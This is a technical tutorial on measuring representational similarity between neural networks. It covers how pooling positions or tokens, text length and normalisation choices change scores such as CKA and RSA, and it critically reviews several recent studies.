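When a dog appears in a different place from one picture to the next, the picture's row in the flattened matrix changes. But if one network's grid is a scrambled copy of another's, with the same scrambling for every picture, linear CKA and Procrustes distance treat the two networks as identical, because the scrambling only reorders the columns of the flattened matrix.

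In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) proposed treating each position as its own sample to prevent this. The rotation that aligns the two networks can then mix channels, but it must be the same at every position and cannot move anything between positions. This comparison also takes much less computation, because it involves $C$ columns instead of $S \times C$, and its value stabilises with fewer images. However, both networks need grids of the same size.

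They also considered allowing one network's whole grid to shift horizontally or vertically before the comparison, with values that leave one edge wrapping around to the opposite edge and the same shift applied to every image. In the convolutional networks they tested, the best shift was usually close to zero, so they left this step out of their main analysis.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) provide indirect support for keeping positions fixed between networks in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. They joined the early layers of one small convolutional network to the later layers of another, trained from different starting weights, using a fitted map that acted on the channels the same way at every position. The joined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. Such a map could not have corrected a difference in how the two networks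 arrange positions. Both results concern convolutional networks of similar design, whose architecture ties each grid cell to a region of the image.

### A dog and a cat

An example with two positions, left and right, and two channels, one for dogs and one for cats, shows the effect on pairs of pictures. A dog on the left gives (1, 0) at the left position and (0, 0) at the right. Flattening turns this into (1, 0, 0, 0), and a dog on the right into (0, 0, 1, 0). The inner product of these two vectors is 0, the same as that of a dog on the left and a cat on the left, which flattens to (0, 1, 0, 0). Averaging gives (½, 0) for both dogs and (0, ½) for the cat.

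The table shows cosine similarities, which are inner products divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For free matching, the analyst rearranges the positions of one image to maximise the inner product.

| Pair of pictures | Flattening | Averaging | Free matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog left; dog right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog left; cat left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog left and cat right; cat left and dog right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
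| Dog and cat both left; dog left and cat right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Neither flattening nor averaging is neutral. With flattening, the same dog in a new position counts as a difference. Averaging gives "dog left, cat right" the same representation as its mirror image, which would be a serious loss if the network's task were to describe the scene. The last row shows how averaging differs from free matching. Averaging keeps only the total for each channel, so it loses whether the dog and cat responses occurred at the same position. Matching moves whole vectors, so it preserves which responses occur together.

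### Why flattening compares position by position

The inner product of two flattened rows multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the entries can be grouped by position:

$$K^{\text{flat}}_{ij} = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{c=1}^{C} v_{i,s,c}\,v_{j,s,c} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \langle v_{i,s}, v_{j,s}\rangle$$

Position 1 of one picture meets only position 1 of the other. For averaged rows, the sums multiply out to every combination of positions:

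$$K^{\text{avg}}_{ij} = \Big\langle \tfrac1S\sum_{s} v_{i,s},\ \tfrac1S\sum_{t} v_{j,t}\Big\rangle = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \langle v_{i,s}, v_{j,t}\rangle$$

Both kernels (tables of similarities between pictures) use the same underlying numbers. For each pair of pictures, let $A_{st} = \langle v_{i,s}, v_{j,t}\rangle$ be the inner product between position $s$ of one and position $t$ of the other. Flattening adds up the diagonal of $A$, and averaging takes the mean of all its entries. Free matching chooses one entry from each row and column so that the total is as large as possible:

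$$K^{\text{match}}_{ij} = \max_{\pi}\ \sum_{s=1}^{S} A_{s,\pi(s)}$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing the positions of one picture with those of the other. The matched value can never be smaller than the flattened one, because leaving everything in place is one of the allowed pairings. Averaging also fits this description. The mean of the sum over all possible pairings is $S$ times $K^{\text{avg}}_{ij}$, and CKA ignores the constant factor. Averaging thus scores a typical rearrangement of the picture, and matching scores the best one.

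### Free matching in practice

Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2024) proposed the matched kernel in *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks*. They argue that in a vision network the channels encode what is in a picture and the positions encode where it is, and that the similarity between two pictures should depend on what is in them rather than where. For example, a classifier trained on rotated pictures may produce the same vectors for a picture and its rotated version, but at different positions. Flattening then gives a low similarity, even though the network has learned to ignore the rotation.

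The earlier proposal by Williams and colleagues uses one shift for each pair of networks, although it has since been described as finding the best shift for each pair of pictures. Choosing a shift for each pair of pictures would be a useful compromise between flattening and free matching. It would account for an object that has moved, but on a grid with more than two positions it would generally fail when two objects swap places.

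Matching gives a similarity for each pair of pictures but no common set of rows. It works with measures built on such similarities, including CKA, RSA and mutual k-NN. CCA, Procrustes distance and the ridge readout need rows, so they cannot use it directly.

The other difficulty is computing time. Finding the best pairing is the standard assignment problem. The solvers used by Wald and colleagues solve it exactly in time that grows with the cube of $S$, although their paper calls the problem NP-hard, a label for problems with no known fast solution. Doubling the height and width of the grid multiplies $S$ by 4 and the time by about 64. On one processor core, the fastest exact solver took 4.3 milliseconds per pair of pictures for 256 positions and 1.5 seconds for 4,096. A thousand pictures form about half a million pairs, so at 4,096 positions the full table would take almost nine days without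 parallel processing.

They tried three approximations, all of which start by sorting each picture's vectors by length. The simplest goes from the longest vector to the shortest and pairs each with its best remaining match. It did hardly better than leaving positions in place. The second matches the longest vectors exactly and the rest by the simple method. This was not good enough either, which means that much of the similarity must come from shorter vectors. The best divides the sorted vectors into groups and matches exactly within each group. At 4,096 positions, with groups of 128, it took 43 milliseconds per pair and reached 92.8% of the best possible similarity, compared with 57.9% for no matching. Groups of 512, which they used for most experiments, reached 96.8% in 171 milliseconds.

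### What matching changes

To test the effect of a simple shift, Wald and colleagues cut two overlapping squares of 64 by 64 pixels from each of ten small pictures, one from the upper left corner and one from the lower left. The two squares share 44 of their 64 rows of pixels. The team passed all 20 squares through a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, and computed the similarities between them. When each position was compared only with the same position in the other square, overlapping squares were hardly more similar than unrelated ones until the last layer, where repeated pooling had removed most of the position information. With matching, overlapping squares were clearly more similar than unrelated ones at every layer. A vision transformer gave a similar result, although its similarities were lower overall.

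For a more realistic test, they searched for pictures of the same objects in a collection of video frames that show scenes from different angles. For each of 2,000 frames they retrieved the most similar of 5,000 others, excluding frames from the same video, and scored how well the objects in the two frames agreed. A score of 1 means the same objects in the same numbers. These are the results with cosine similarity:

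| Model | Positions in place | Free matching |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPSeg | 0.280 | 0.835 |
| SAM | 0.614 | 0.804 |
| BiT-50 | 0.750 | 0.846 |
| CLIP | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.827 | 0.876 |

Matching helped every model, but by very different amounts. CLIPSeg and SAM, which are built to outline objects and have many positions, gained most. SAM is far ahead of CLIPSeg with positions in place but slightly behind it with matching, so the choice of method reverses their ranking. The benefit also depends on the images. On street scenes from the Cityscapes data set, where most frames contain the same kinds of things, gains with cosine similarity were between 0.008 and 0.032, and with plain inner products two of the five models got worse.

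The main thing missing from this evidence is a comparison between matching and averaging. Retrieval systems usually represent a picture by a single vector without positions, and the study acknowledges that it did not test matching against them. Averaging also works for the moved dog in the toy example, so the results show that strict alignment worsens comparisons, but not whether matching is better than a plain average.

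Another experiment tested whether pictures with similar representations also get similar predictions from the same classifier. If so, the correlation between representational similarity and the difference in predicted class probabilities should be strongly negative. With cosine similarity, matching strengthened this correlation from −0.192 to −0.276 for ResNet101 and from −0.046 to −0.100 for a vision transformer, but weakened it from −0.134 to −0.098 for the convolutional network ConvNeXt V2. All these correlations are weak, so neither kernel explains much of the similarity between the classifiers' predictions for different pictures.

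When Wald and colleagues compared layers within one network, matching positions instead of flattening them changed CKA scores by between about −0.2 and +0.2 on Tiny-ImageNet, a data set of small photographs. Early layers became more similar to each other and middle layers less similar. On CIFAR-100, which has even smaller pictures, the earliest layers became less similar. Between separately trained networks on CIFAR-100, the changes ran from −0.175 to +0.025. Most were negative, so flattening usually made these networks look somewhat more alike than matching did. The drops were concentrated in the early layers, where the grids are large.

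The team describes these changes as modest. Changes of that size could still reorder models with close scores if they differed between models, but the team did not rank models by CKA under both rules. They also do not recommend a kernel for comparisons between models, because they had no quantitative benchmark for choosing one. A suitable benchmark would need pairs of networks with a known degree of similarity, and the best choice might still depend on whether that similarity involved position.

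### Position as part of the representation

The case for matching assumes that differences in position should be ignored. This is reasonable for a network that only names the main object in a photograph, but much less so for one that outlines objects or describes scenes. Researchers often study position as part of what a network represents. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) uses RSA to test whether the activations of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL are arranged by where objects are or by their colour and shape. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) computes CKA between each token and the patches at every position of the input, and interprets a peak at the token's own position as evidence that the network retains positional information. Neither analysis would work with a measure that ignored position.

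Even when a comparison ignores position, the vectors may still contain information about it. In deeper layers, each vector depends on a wide area around its position, and a transformer adds position information to its patches at the start. Two pictures with the same objects in different places can therefore have different vectors, and even free matching will then treat the pictures as different.

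Later work suggests that comparisons can mislead even with the right spatial rule. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that when a network's inputs have a symmetry, many different representations can serve the network equally well but produce different tables of similarities between inputs. A measure that is invariant to rotation does not help, because these representations are not simple rotations of each other. The effect also appears in networks trained on images, where the symmetry is not visible in the pixels. Two networks with the same abilities could therefore differ under flattening, averaging and matching alike.

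### Comparing architectures with different pooling

Convolutional networks have no class token, so a comparison with a transformer can end up matching flattened feature maps against a class token alone. A mismatch in how positions are combined can lower the similarity score by itself, as the toy network shows with four pictures: a dog on the left, a dog on the right, a cat on the left and a cat on the right. Flattening gives four rows at right angles to each other, while averaging gives two pairs of identical rows. Linear CKA between the flattened and averaged versions is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, even though both come from the same activations.

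Another network might have just two units, one equal to 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the other equal to 1 for left and −1 for right. Its CKA with the flattened original would be $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. It would therefore rank as more similar to the original than an exact copy would if the analyst averaged the copy's positions.

In *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) used image models to predict EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, from ten people looking at photographs. They standardised each model's activations, reduced them to 3,000 components and fitted a linear regression. The score is the highest correlation over time between predicted and measured responses to 200 new photographs, averaged over electrodes and people. The models include CLIP-RN50, a convolutional network, and CLIP-ViT, a transformer, both trained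 to match images with their captions. They also include DINOv2, a transformer trained on images alone.

| Model and what the regression receives | All layers together | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-RN50, feature maps | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| CLIP-ViT, class token | 0.476 | 0.448 |
| CLIP-ViT, mean of patches | 0.478 | 0.459 |
| CLIP-ViT, class token and all patches | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| DINOv2, class token | 0.477 | 0.448 |
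| DINOv2, mean of patches | 0.505 | 0.467 |
| DINOv2, class token and all patches | 0.656 | 0.660 |

When the transformer version of CLIP is represented by its class token, the convolutional version leads it by 0.183. When the transformer also keeps its positions, the lead shrinks to 0.019, so about nine tenths of the apparent difference between architectures came from pooling. For single layers, the same change moves DINOv2 from far below all six convolutional networks in the study to 0.006 above the best of them, AlexNet, which scores 0.654. A lead that small means little when scores vary so much between people.

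These are prediction scores, and CKA might respond differently. Keeping all patches also gives the regression many more inputs, so some of the improvement may not come from position. The study did not test this by shuffling the patches separately for each picture, which would remove most of the position information without changing the amount of data. Baghel and colleagues also did not average the convolutional networks' feature maps, which would have been another way to make the pooling equal.

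Using the class token for every model can also treat them unequally, because its relation to the patches changes with model size. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied four sizes of DINOv2 with register tokens, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch and can store information about the whole image. They used linear CKA to compare the usual final class-token output with one computed by restricting the last attention step to the patches. Agreement was almost perfect in the two smaller models but much lower in the two larger ones. In the largest, an output based only on the registers was closer to the usual output than the patch-only version was.

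The restricted output is a weighted mix of patches, so the result does not directly measure how well the class token agrees with a plain average. It does suggest that, in a study of how similarity changes with model size, swapping one for the other could matter little for a small model and a great deal for a large one. Larger versions without registers had the same problem, because the residual connection lets the class token keep its earlier content and depend little on the patches at the last layer.

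The pooling step used in training can also make two networks' representations differ. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that tokens in a transformer with a class token clearly reflect their own place in the image, while those in a ResNet do so much less. A transformer trained with global average pooling instead of a class token also lost much of this link to position in its higher layers. Part of what looks like a difference between architectures may therefore come from pooling during training. Pooling both networks the same way afterwards cannot remove that part, and the analyst may not want to remove it, since it is a real difference between the trained networks.

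The analyst can still avoid adding a difference by pooling both networks the same way. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* treats all the channels at one position of a ResNet as a token, like a transformer's. The analyst can then average both networks' tokens or flatten both, and linear CKA works either way, even if the grids differ in size. If the two methods rank the models differently, the claim has to include the pooling rule, because the networks may be similar in how they represent the things in a picture but not in how they represent their locations.

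## Combining tokens in text: last token, mean and sequence length

An image model usually divides every picture into the same number of positions, but texts have different numbers of tokens. Flattening would give rows of different widths, and token 5 of one sentence has no particular relation to token 5 of another. The analyst therefore has to reduce each text to one vector in some other way, and the result can depend on the text's length.

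### Pooling rules

Let $h_t$ be the activation vector of token $t$ in a text of $n$ tokens, taken at the chosen layer and readout point.

| Rule | Vector for the text | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $h_n$ | One position |
| Mean | $\frac1n\sum_t h_t$ | All tokens equally |
| Maximum | For each unit, its largest value over the tokens | One token per unit, often a different one for each unit |
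| Attention pooling | $\sum_t a_t h_t$, with weights that add up to 1 | Mainly the tokens to which the network's own attention gives weight |
| Class token | The vector of a special token at the start | Whatever the network gathers there |
| End token | The vector of a special token at the end | Whatever the network gathers there |

An analyst who uses the mean must also decide which tokens to include, because averaging over a caption alone gives a different result from averaging over the caption and the instruction before it.

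Averaging keeps the centre of the token vectors and loses how they spread around it. Two tokens at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same mean as two tokens at (1, 0). In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts have similar means but differently spread tokens. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the score averaged 0.396 for the language model BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, a version of BERT trained further to give similar texts similar vectors. Most models with such training scored lower than the models they started from, although one, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, scored higher (0.313 against 0.242). The low scores occur because the tokens within each text lie close together. Averaging therefore loses more in BERT than in GTE-base, which matters when comparing the two.

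### Early tokens in causal models

Most current language models use causal masking, so the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. BERT has no such mask. In a causal model, a class token at the start would have the same vector for every text because nothing comes before it. A plain mean also gives the beginning of a text extra influence, because the first word can affect all later vectors while the last word affects only its own.

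*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two sentences that begin "She loves summer" and continue with either "but dislikes the heat" or "for the warm evenings". The first three words have the same vectors in both sentences. Suppose the shared beginning, with vector $a$, makes up half of each average, and the endings, with vectors $b$ and $b'$, make up the other half. If all three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the averages $(a+b)/2$ and $(a+b')/2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though the similarity between $b$ and $b'$ is 0.

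With mean pooling, the causal model Mistral-7B did poorly at telling a paraphrase from a sentence that began similarly but meant something else. Last-token pooling worked well on the same sentences, but failed when the team added one random token to the end of each. Their solution was to enter the text twice and average only over the second copy, whose tokens can draw on the whole of the first. This raised scores on a standard benchmark for text embeddings by over 9% without further training.

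Using mean pooling for both BERT and a causal model doesn't quite treat them equally, because every vector in BERT's average can reflect the whole text, while most of the vectors in the causal model's average reflect only part of it.

### Why averaging makes longer texts look more alike

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive a second problem with the mean. It starts from anisotropy, the tendency of activation vectors to share a common direction. They write each token's vector as

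$$h_t = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon_t$$

where $\mu$ is the direction that all tokens in a layer share and $\varepsilon_t$ is independent noise with variance 1 in each of $d$ units. Averaging $n$ tokens leaves $\mu$ as it was but divides the size of the noise by $\sqrt n$. The squared length of the average is then about $\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2 d/n$. For two unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the inner product of the averages is about $\|\mu\|^2$, because independent noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Dividing by the two lengths gives

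$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

This value rises with the length of either text, even though the texts share no content. Mitra and Kumar checked the mechanism on random vectors with 4,096 units, a shared direction of length 10 and $\sigma = 1$, which makes $\rho$ about 41.

| Tokens in the two texts | Expected cosine |
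|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.71 |
| 100 and 333 | 0.80 |

The derivation is sound under its assumptions, but these numbers overstate the effect of text length in a strongly anisotropic model. Mitra and Kumar assume a shared direction much longer than the noise, and cite cosines between random tokens that often exceed 0.5. In their experiment, though, the noise vector of a single token has a length of about 64, more than six times that of the shared direction, so two random tokens have a cosine of only 0.02. If the cosine between tokens is 0.5, then $\rho$ is 1, and the expected cosine rises by 0.08, from 0.91 for two 10-token texts to 0.99 for two 100-token texts, compared with a rise of 0.51 in the experiment.

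The effect is small when the shared direction is very weak, because all cosines stay near 0, and when it is dominant, because they start near 1. Going from 10 to 100 tokens raises the cosine most when $\rho$ is about 32, close to the value in the experiment. Even a small rise can matter in a strongly anisotropic model, because the differences due to content are also small.

### Length in real texts

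Liu and Shu (2026) ran a cleaner test on real text in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, so the authors and topics were the same at every length. When they averaged the token vectors from the language model DeBERTa-v3, the mean cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150.

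If the formula is fitted to the first of these values, it predicts 0.993 at 150 words, so the real rise is slower. A likely reason is that the tokens of one text are not independent. A comment about taxes moves many of its tokens in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that. Giving each text a component of its own, with squared length $\tau^2$, changes the expected cosine of two unrelated texts of $n$ tokens to

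$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \tau^2 + \sigma^2 d/n}$$

which levels off below 1. In long texts, what keeps the averages apart is mostly the text's own component, which is what the analyst wants to measure. In short texts, token noise also keeps them apart.

The direction of the effect also varies between encoders. BGE, which is trained for sentence similarity, showed an even larger rise on the Reddit comments, from 0.452 to 0.612. But mpnet, also trained for this, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 on those comments, with no clear trend. On Stack Exchange answers, its cosines fell with length up to about 40 words. An analyst therefore cannot correct for length by assuming that longer texts always look more alike.

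An effect of this size can produce an apparent finding. Liu had earlier reported that the comments of conservative Reddit users became more alike after late 2022, while those of left-leaning users changed far less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between the groups remained. Conservative users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, and Liu had mistaken this pattern for a change in content. Liu's earlier study also used averages of up to 256 tokens for its main result but the class token of texts cut at 128 tokens for a follow-up on long-standing users, so the two results were not comparable.

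Subtracting the average vector of all comments should remove the direction they share, but in DeBERTa the mean cosine still depended on length, in a different way. It was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150.

### From similar texts to similar networks

Length also affects comparisons between networks, because RSA with cosine distance and mutual k-NN both start from cosines between texts within each network, like those above. Suppose two networks' shared directions are unrelated and their noise is independent, with the strengths used in the synthetic experiment, and the texts have between 10 and 100 tokens. Long texts would be close together and short texts far apart in both networks, so the two RDMs would correlate above 0.9 even though neither network represents any content. Mutual k-NN would also exceed its chance level, because the longest texts tend to be the nearest neighbours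 of all the others in both networks.

Researchers often estimate a chance baseline by shuffling the texts of one network. This breaks the match in length as well as in content, so the score drops and agreement due to length looks real. Shuffling only among texts of similar length, as Liu and Shu did with the comments, keeps the length effect in the baseline. When the other network processes images, caption length can raise the score only if it correlates with something in the pictures, such as the number of objects.

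### Does length explain "Python proximity"?

Mitra and Kumar applied their argument to reports that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. They used 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and averaged each solution's token vectors in four code models. A language's Python proximity is the cosine similarity between its solution and the Python one, minus its average similarity to the other languages, averaged over the middle half of the layers.

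They then predicted Python proximity from the length ratio (the smallest token count divided by the largest). The ratio alone explained 52 to 75% of the variance across problems. Adding the depth of the code's syntax tree and the share of tokens in common raised this by at most about one percentage point. When they replaced the cosine with linear CKA in CodeLlama-7B, the explained variance fell from 72% to 13%, and the standardised coefficient of the length ratio changed from +0.86 to −0.37.

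Sentence translations showed a similar pattern in Mistral-7B. The length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity for 442 English–French pairs and 33% for 428 English–German pairs, but less than 1% of the variance in CKA. Mitra and Kumar conclude that Python and English look central because their texts have fewer tokens, and that CKA removes this advantage.

The first half of that conclusion conflicts with their formula, in which shorter texts have lower cosines. With the synthetic experiment's values, the expected cosine is 0.75 between a 100-token Python solution and a 150-token Java solution, and 0.79 between two 150-token solutions. Compact code should therefore make Python look less central. The positive coefficient is consistent with this, because it means that Python looks closest on problems where the solutions have nearly the same length. Length may well explain why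 Python's proximity varies between problems, but this mechanism cannot explain why Python would look more central than other languages on average.

The explained variance may also include real differences in content. A Java solution much longer than the Python one may use a different method, and a translation of very different length may be loose. Either difference would rightly lower the similarity. Liu and Shu's shortened comments avoid most of this problem, but a regression on natural pairs does not.

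The second half of the conclusion rests on CKA, and switching to it changes the measure and the tokens compared as well as the pooling. Here each row is a token and the two matrices represent two texts in the same network, whereas in the earlier comparisons each row was an input and the matrices came from two networks. CKA needs matching rows, so Mitra and Kumar kept only tokens with the same spelling in both texts and required at least three per pair. For an English and a French sentence, such tokens are likely to be names, numbers and punctuation. An averaged cosine over the same tokens would be a fairer comparison, because only the measure would differ.

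Mitra and Kumar's explanation of why length doesn't affect CKA is also partly wrong. They say CKA is invariant to invertible linear maps and treat a shift along $\mu$ as one of these. But Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA because it lacks that invariance, and a shift is not a linear map. Centring does remove a shift, but Mitra and Kumar's formula has no centring step, and they write elsewhere that linear CKA is not invariant to translation.

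Details of the calculation also seem to matter. Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is the same quantity as an older statistic, the RV coefficient. Mitra and Kumar report the two as separate measures on the same code, with a length coefficient of +0.51 for RV and −0.37 for CKA. The two calculations must therefore differ in some step, and that difference alone is enough to reverse the sign.

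The CKA values are hard to interpret. In Mistral-7B the average was 0.9997 for both language pairs, which Mitra and Kumar take as evidence that the model represents the languages in almost the same way. However, two sets of three independent noise vectors with 4,096 units have an expected CKA of about 0.999, because vectors with that many dimensions are nearly at right angles within each set, which makes the two tables of inner products similar. Real activations are less random, so their chance level may be lower, but nobody can tell whether 0.9997 is high without the score for mismatched sentences. The scores also varied by only about 0.001 between sentence pairs. A measure that stays this close to its maximum would show little dependence on sequence length even if length could affect it.

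Mitra and Kumar also compared 400 captions of varying length with one image of random noise in CLIP, which has separate encoders for text and images. Caption length explained 21% of the variance in cosine similarity when CLIP's usual end token represented the caption, and less than 1% when the mean of the tokens did. They attribute the second result to weak anisotropy in CLIP, which they say makes $\rho$ small. By their definition, though, a weaker shared direction makes $\rho$ larger. The formula also assumes that both averages contain the same shared direction, which is doubtful for vectors from two different encoders. Even so, the end-token result suggests that avoiding the mean does not remove all dependence on length.

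The criticism has less force against the claim that multilingual models work internally in English, because two studies of that claim use methods that don't compare texts by the cosine of averaged tokens. Mitra and Kumar describe the main studies as relying on that measure. However, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reads only the last token of each prompt. It uses the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to an intermediate layer to see which word it would produce there. When Llama-2 translated the French word for "flower" into Chinese, its middle layers favoured the English word. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) also uses the logit lens, along with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its output.

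### Averaging the tokens that a model generates

In the study that asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in a caption, Wang and colleagues averaged the tokens of the model's reply instead of the caption's own. As noted earlier, this gave an alignment with DINOv2 of 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the prompt, and part of the gap may come from reading the final layer. They also compared ways of pooling the 128 tokens of each reply, using 1,024 captions from Wikipedia:

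| Pooling of the reply | CKA, corrected for small-sample bias | Mutual k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.411 | 0.154 |
| Maximum | 0.351 | 0.124 |
| Attention pooling | 0.293 | 0.098 |
| Best single token | 0.291 | 0.091 |

The best single token ranked last, even though the team chose its position using the alignment scores. Averaging over the prompt gave no such benefit, as the mean was about as good as single tokens near the end. This is expected if the early tokens of a causal model are poor summaries.

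Whether the reply or the caption matches DINOv2 better depends on the pooling rule. With the mean, the replies shared 12.1% of their ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2, and the captions shared 7.8%. With the last token, the replies shared 2.9% and the captions 6.2%. The replies stop at 128 tokens, often mid-sentence, so their last token can be almost any word.

To test whether averaging raises alignment by itself, whatever the tokens contain, the team added random noise to the averaged vectors, which lowered the alignment. They then shuffled the pictures so that captions no longer matched them. The average lost its advantage over the noisy versions, and overall alignment fell to the level of unrelated representations. The correction for small-sample bias was essential, because under ordinary CKA both the noise and the shuffling raised the score. He and colleagues found something similar when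 they averaged the vectors of several captions of the same picture. Alignment rose with each added caption up to about ten, but not when they shuffled the pairs.

These controls show that averaging alone does not create alignment, but they do not rule out noise reduction as the cause of the gain. If every token contained the same content plus independent noise, the mean would still beat every single token, adding noise would still lower the score, and shuffling would still remove the advantage. Wang and colleagues argue that noise reduction cannot explain the gain because different tokens contain complementary information. Better evidence for complementary information comes from their experiment with descriptions of three different parts of a picture, where mixtures of the three vectors aligned better than any one of them.

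Two other differences between reply and prompt could contribute to the gap. The replies all have the same number of tokens, while the captions vary, so length can distort comparisons only among captions. The reply is also new text, and some models write better descriptions than others. OLMo3 aligned more closely with DINOv2 when it was given Qwen3-14B's replies than when it used its own. A ranking of models by their generated tokens therefore partly reflects how well they write. Giving every model the same text would remove that difference, but it would change the question to how the models represent a given text.

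### The better rule depends on caption length

The advantage of generated tokens does not hold for all captions. *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules on six data sets, using Qwen3-8B for the text and DINOv2 for the pictures. The table gives the CKA for averaged reply tokens minus the CKA for averaged caption tokens.

| Data set | Average caption length in tokens | Reply minus caption |
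|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 11.9 | +0.099 |
| CC12M | 24.8 | +0.107 |
| WIT (Wikipedia) | 41.5 | +0.211 |
| Stanford Paragraph Captions | 53.8 | +0.014 |
| DOCCI | 140.8 | −0.144 |
| Densely Captioned Images | 167.0 | −0.067 |

Generated tokens helped with short captions and hurt with long ones. They helped by far the most with Wikipedia captions, the source of Wang and colleagues' main result.

The data sets differ in more than length, so Schnaus and colleagues also varied the captions while keeping the pictures the same, using the smaller model Qwen3-1.7B. On DOCCI, the difference was −0.108 with full captions, −0.057 with the first half of each and +0.087 with only the first sentence. On Densely Captioned Images, it rose from −0.071 with full captions to +0.131 with short human-written ones. The switch therefore depends on the captions and not only on the pictures.

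The team's explanation is that a reply adds visual detail missing from a short caption but has little to add to a long one. The limit of 128 generated tokens may also contribute, since a reply to a 167-token caption can be cut off before covering all of it. Allowing longer replies would distinguish between the two explanations.

The same dependence can reverse a ranking of text models. Schnaus and colleagues tested how well an algorithm could match captions to pictures without any example pairs. They represented the text with either averaged replies from Qwen3-8B or the outputs of one of two dedicated embedding models. With DINOv2 as the vision model, the averaged replies gave the best match of the three on MS COCO, but on the three data sets with detailed captions, they gave the worst match for every vision model tested.

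## Centring, scaling and normalising activations

Once the analyst has chosen a layer and a pooling rule, each input is represented by a row of numbers. Most analysts change these numbers again before computing a score, and many papers call this step "normalisation" without specifying the operation. The word covers several operations with different effects, some of which happen inside the network before the analyst records anything.

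### Operations called normalisation

Let $x_{ij}$ be the activation of unit $j$ for input $i$, and let $m_j$ and $s_j$ be that unit's mean and standard deviation over the inputs. Klabunde and colleagues list the effects of several of these operations, and the others follow from the formulas.

| Operation | New value | Needs the other inputs? | Angles between inputs | Distances between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
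| Centring | $x_{ij} - m_j$ | Yes | Change | Same |
| Standardising | $(x_{ij} - m_j)/s_j$ | Yes | Change | Change |
| Scaling the whole matrix | $x_{ij}/\Vert X\Vert_F$ | Yes | Same | Shrink or grow together |
| Scaling each input to length 1 | $x_{ij}/\Vert x_i\Vert$ | No | Same | Change |
| Subtracting each input's own mean | $x_{ij} - \frac1p\sum_k x_{ik}$ | No | Change | Change |
| Clipping | $\min(x_{ij}, c)$ | Yes, if $c$ is a percentile | Change | Change |
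| Whitening | Row $i$ of $X(X^\top X)^{-1/2}$, after centring | Yes | Change | Change |
| Batch normalisation, after training | $\gamma_j(x_{ij} - \hat m_j)/\hat s_j + \beta_j$ | No, uses stored values | Change | Change |
| Layer normalisation | As defined earlier, within one input | No | Change | Change |

"Centring" can mean subtracting each unit's mean over inputs or each input's mean over units. Correlation distance subtracts each input's mean over units and then scales the input's activation vector to length 1, so it does not centre the units. Layer normalisation starts with the same two steps, apart from a constant factor. These steps leave an RSA score based on correlation distance unchanged, so only the learned gain and offset that follow can change it.

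The term "scaling" is also ambiguous. *Beyond Output Matching* chooses linear CKA partly because it is invariant to scaling, which the paper considers important for a compressed number format whose scale shifts from block to block. However, linear CKA is invariant only when the whole activation matrix is multiplied by a single factor. If blocks of units are scaled by different factors, the score can change.

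Whitening makes the units uncorrelated and gives every direction the same variance. Kornblith and colleagues show that it makes any rotation-invariant measure invariant to every invertible linear map. For two representations of the same width, linear CKA after whitening equals the mean squared canonical correlation. Linear CKA after whitening therefore shares CCA's weakness in very wide layers, where whitening generally makes all pairs of inputs equally far apart.

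### Order and the choice of inputs

The order of centring and scaling can change how similar two inputs appear. Suppose their activations are (1, 0) and (3, 0). Centring gives (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which point in opposite directions, and scaling to length 1 leaves them unchanged. In the reverse order, scaling turns both inputs into (1, 0), and centring then turns both into (0, 0).

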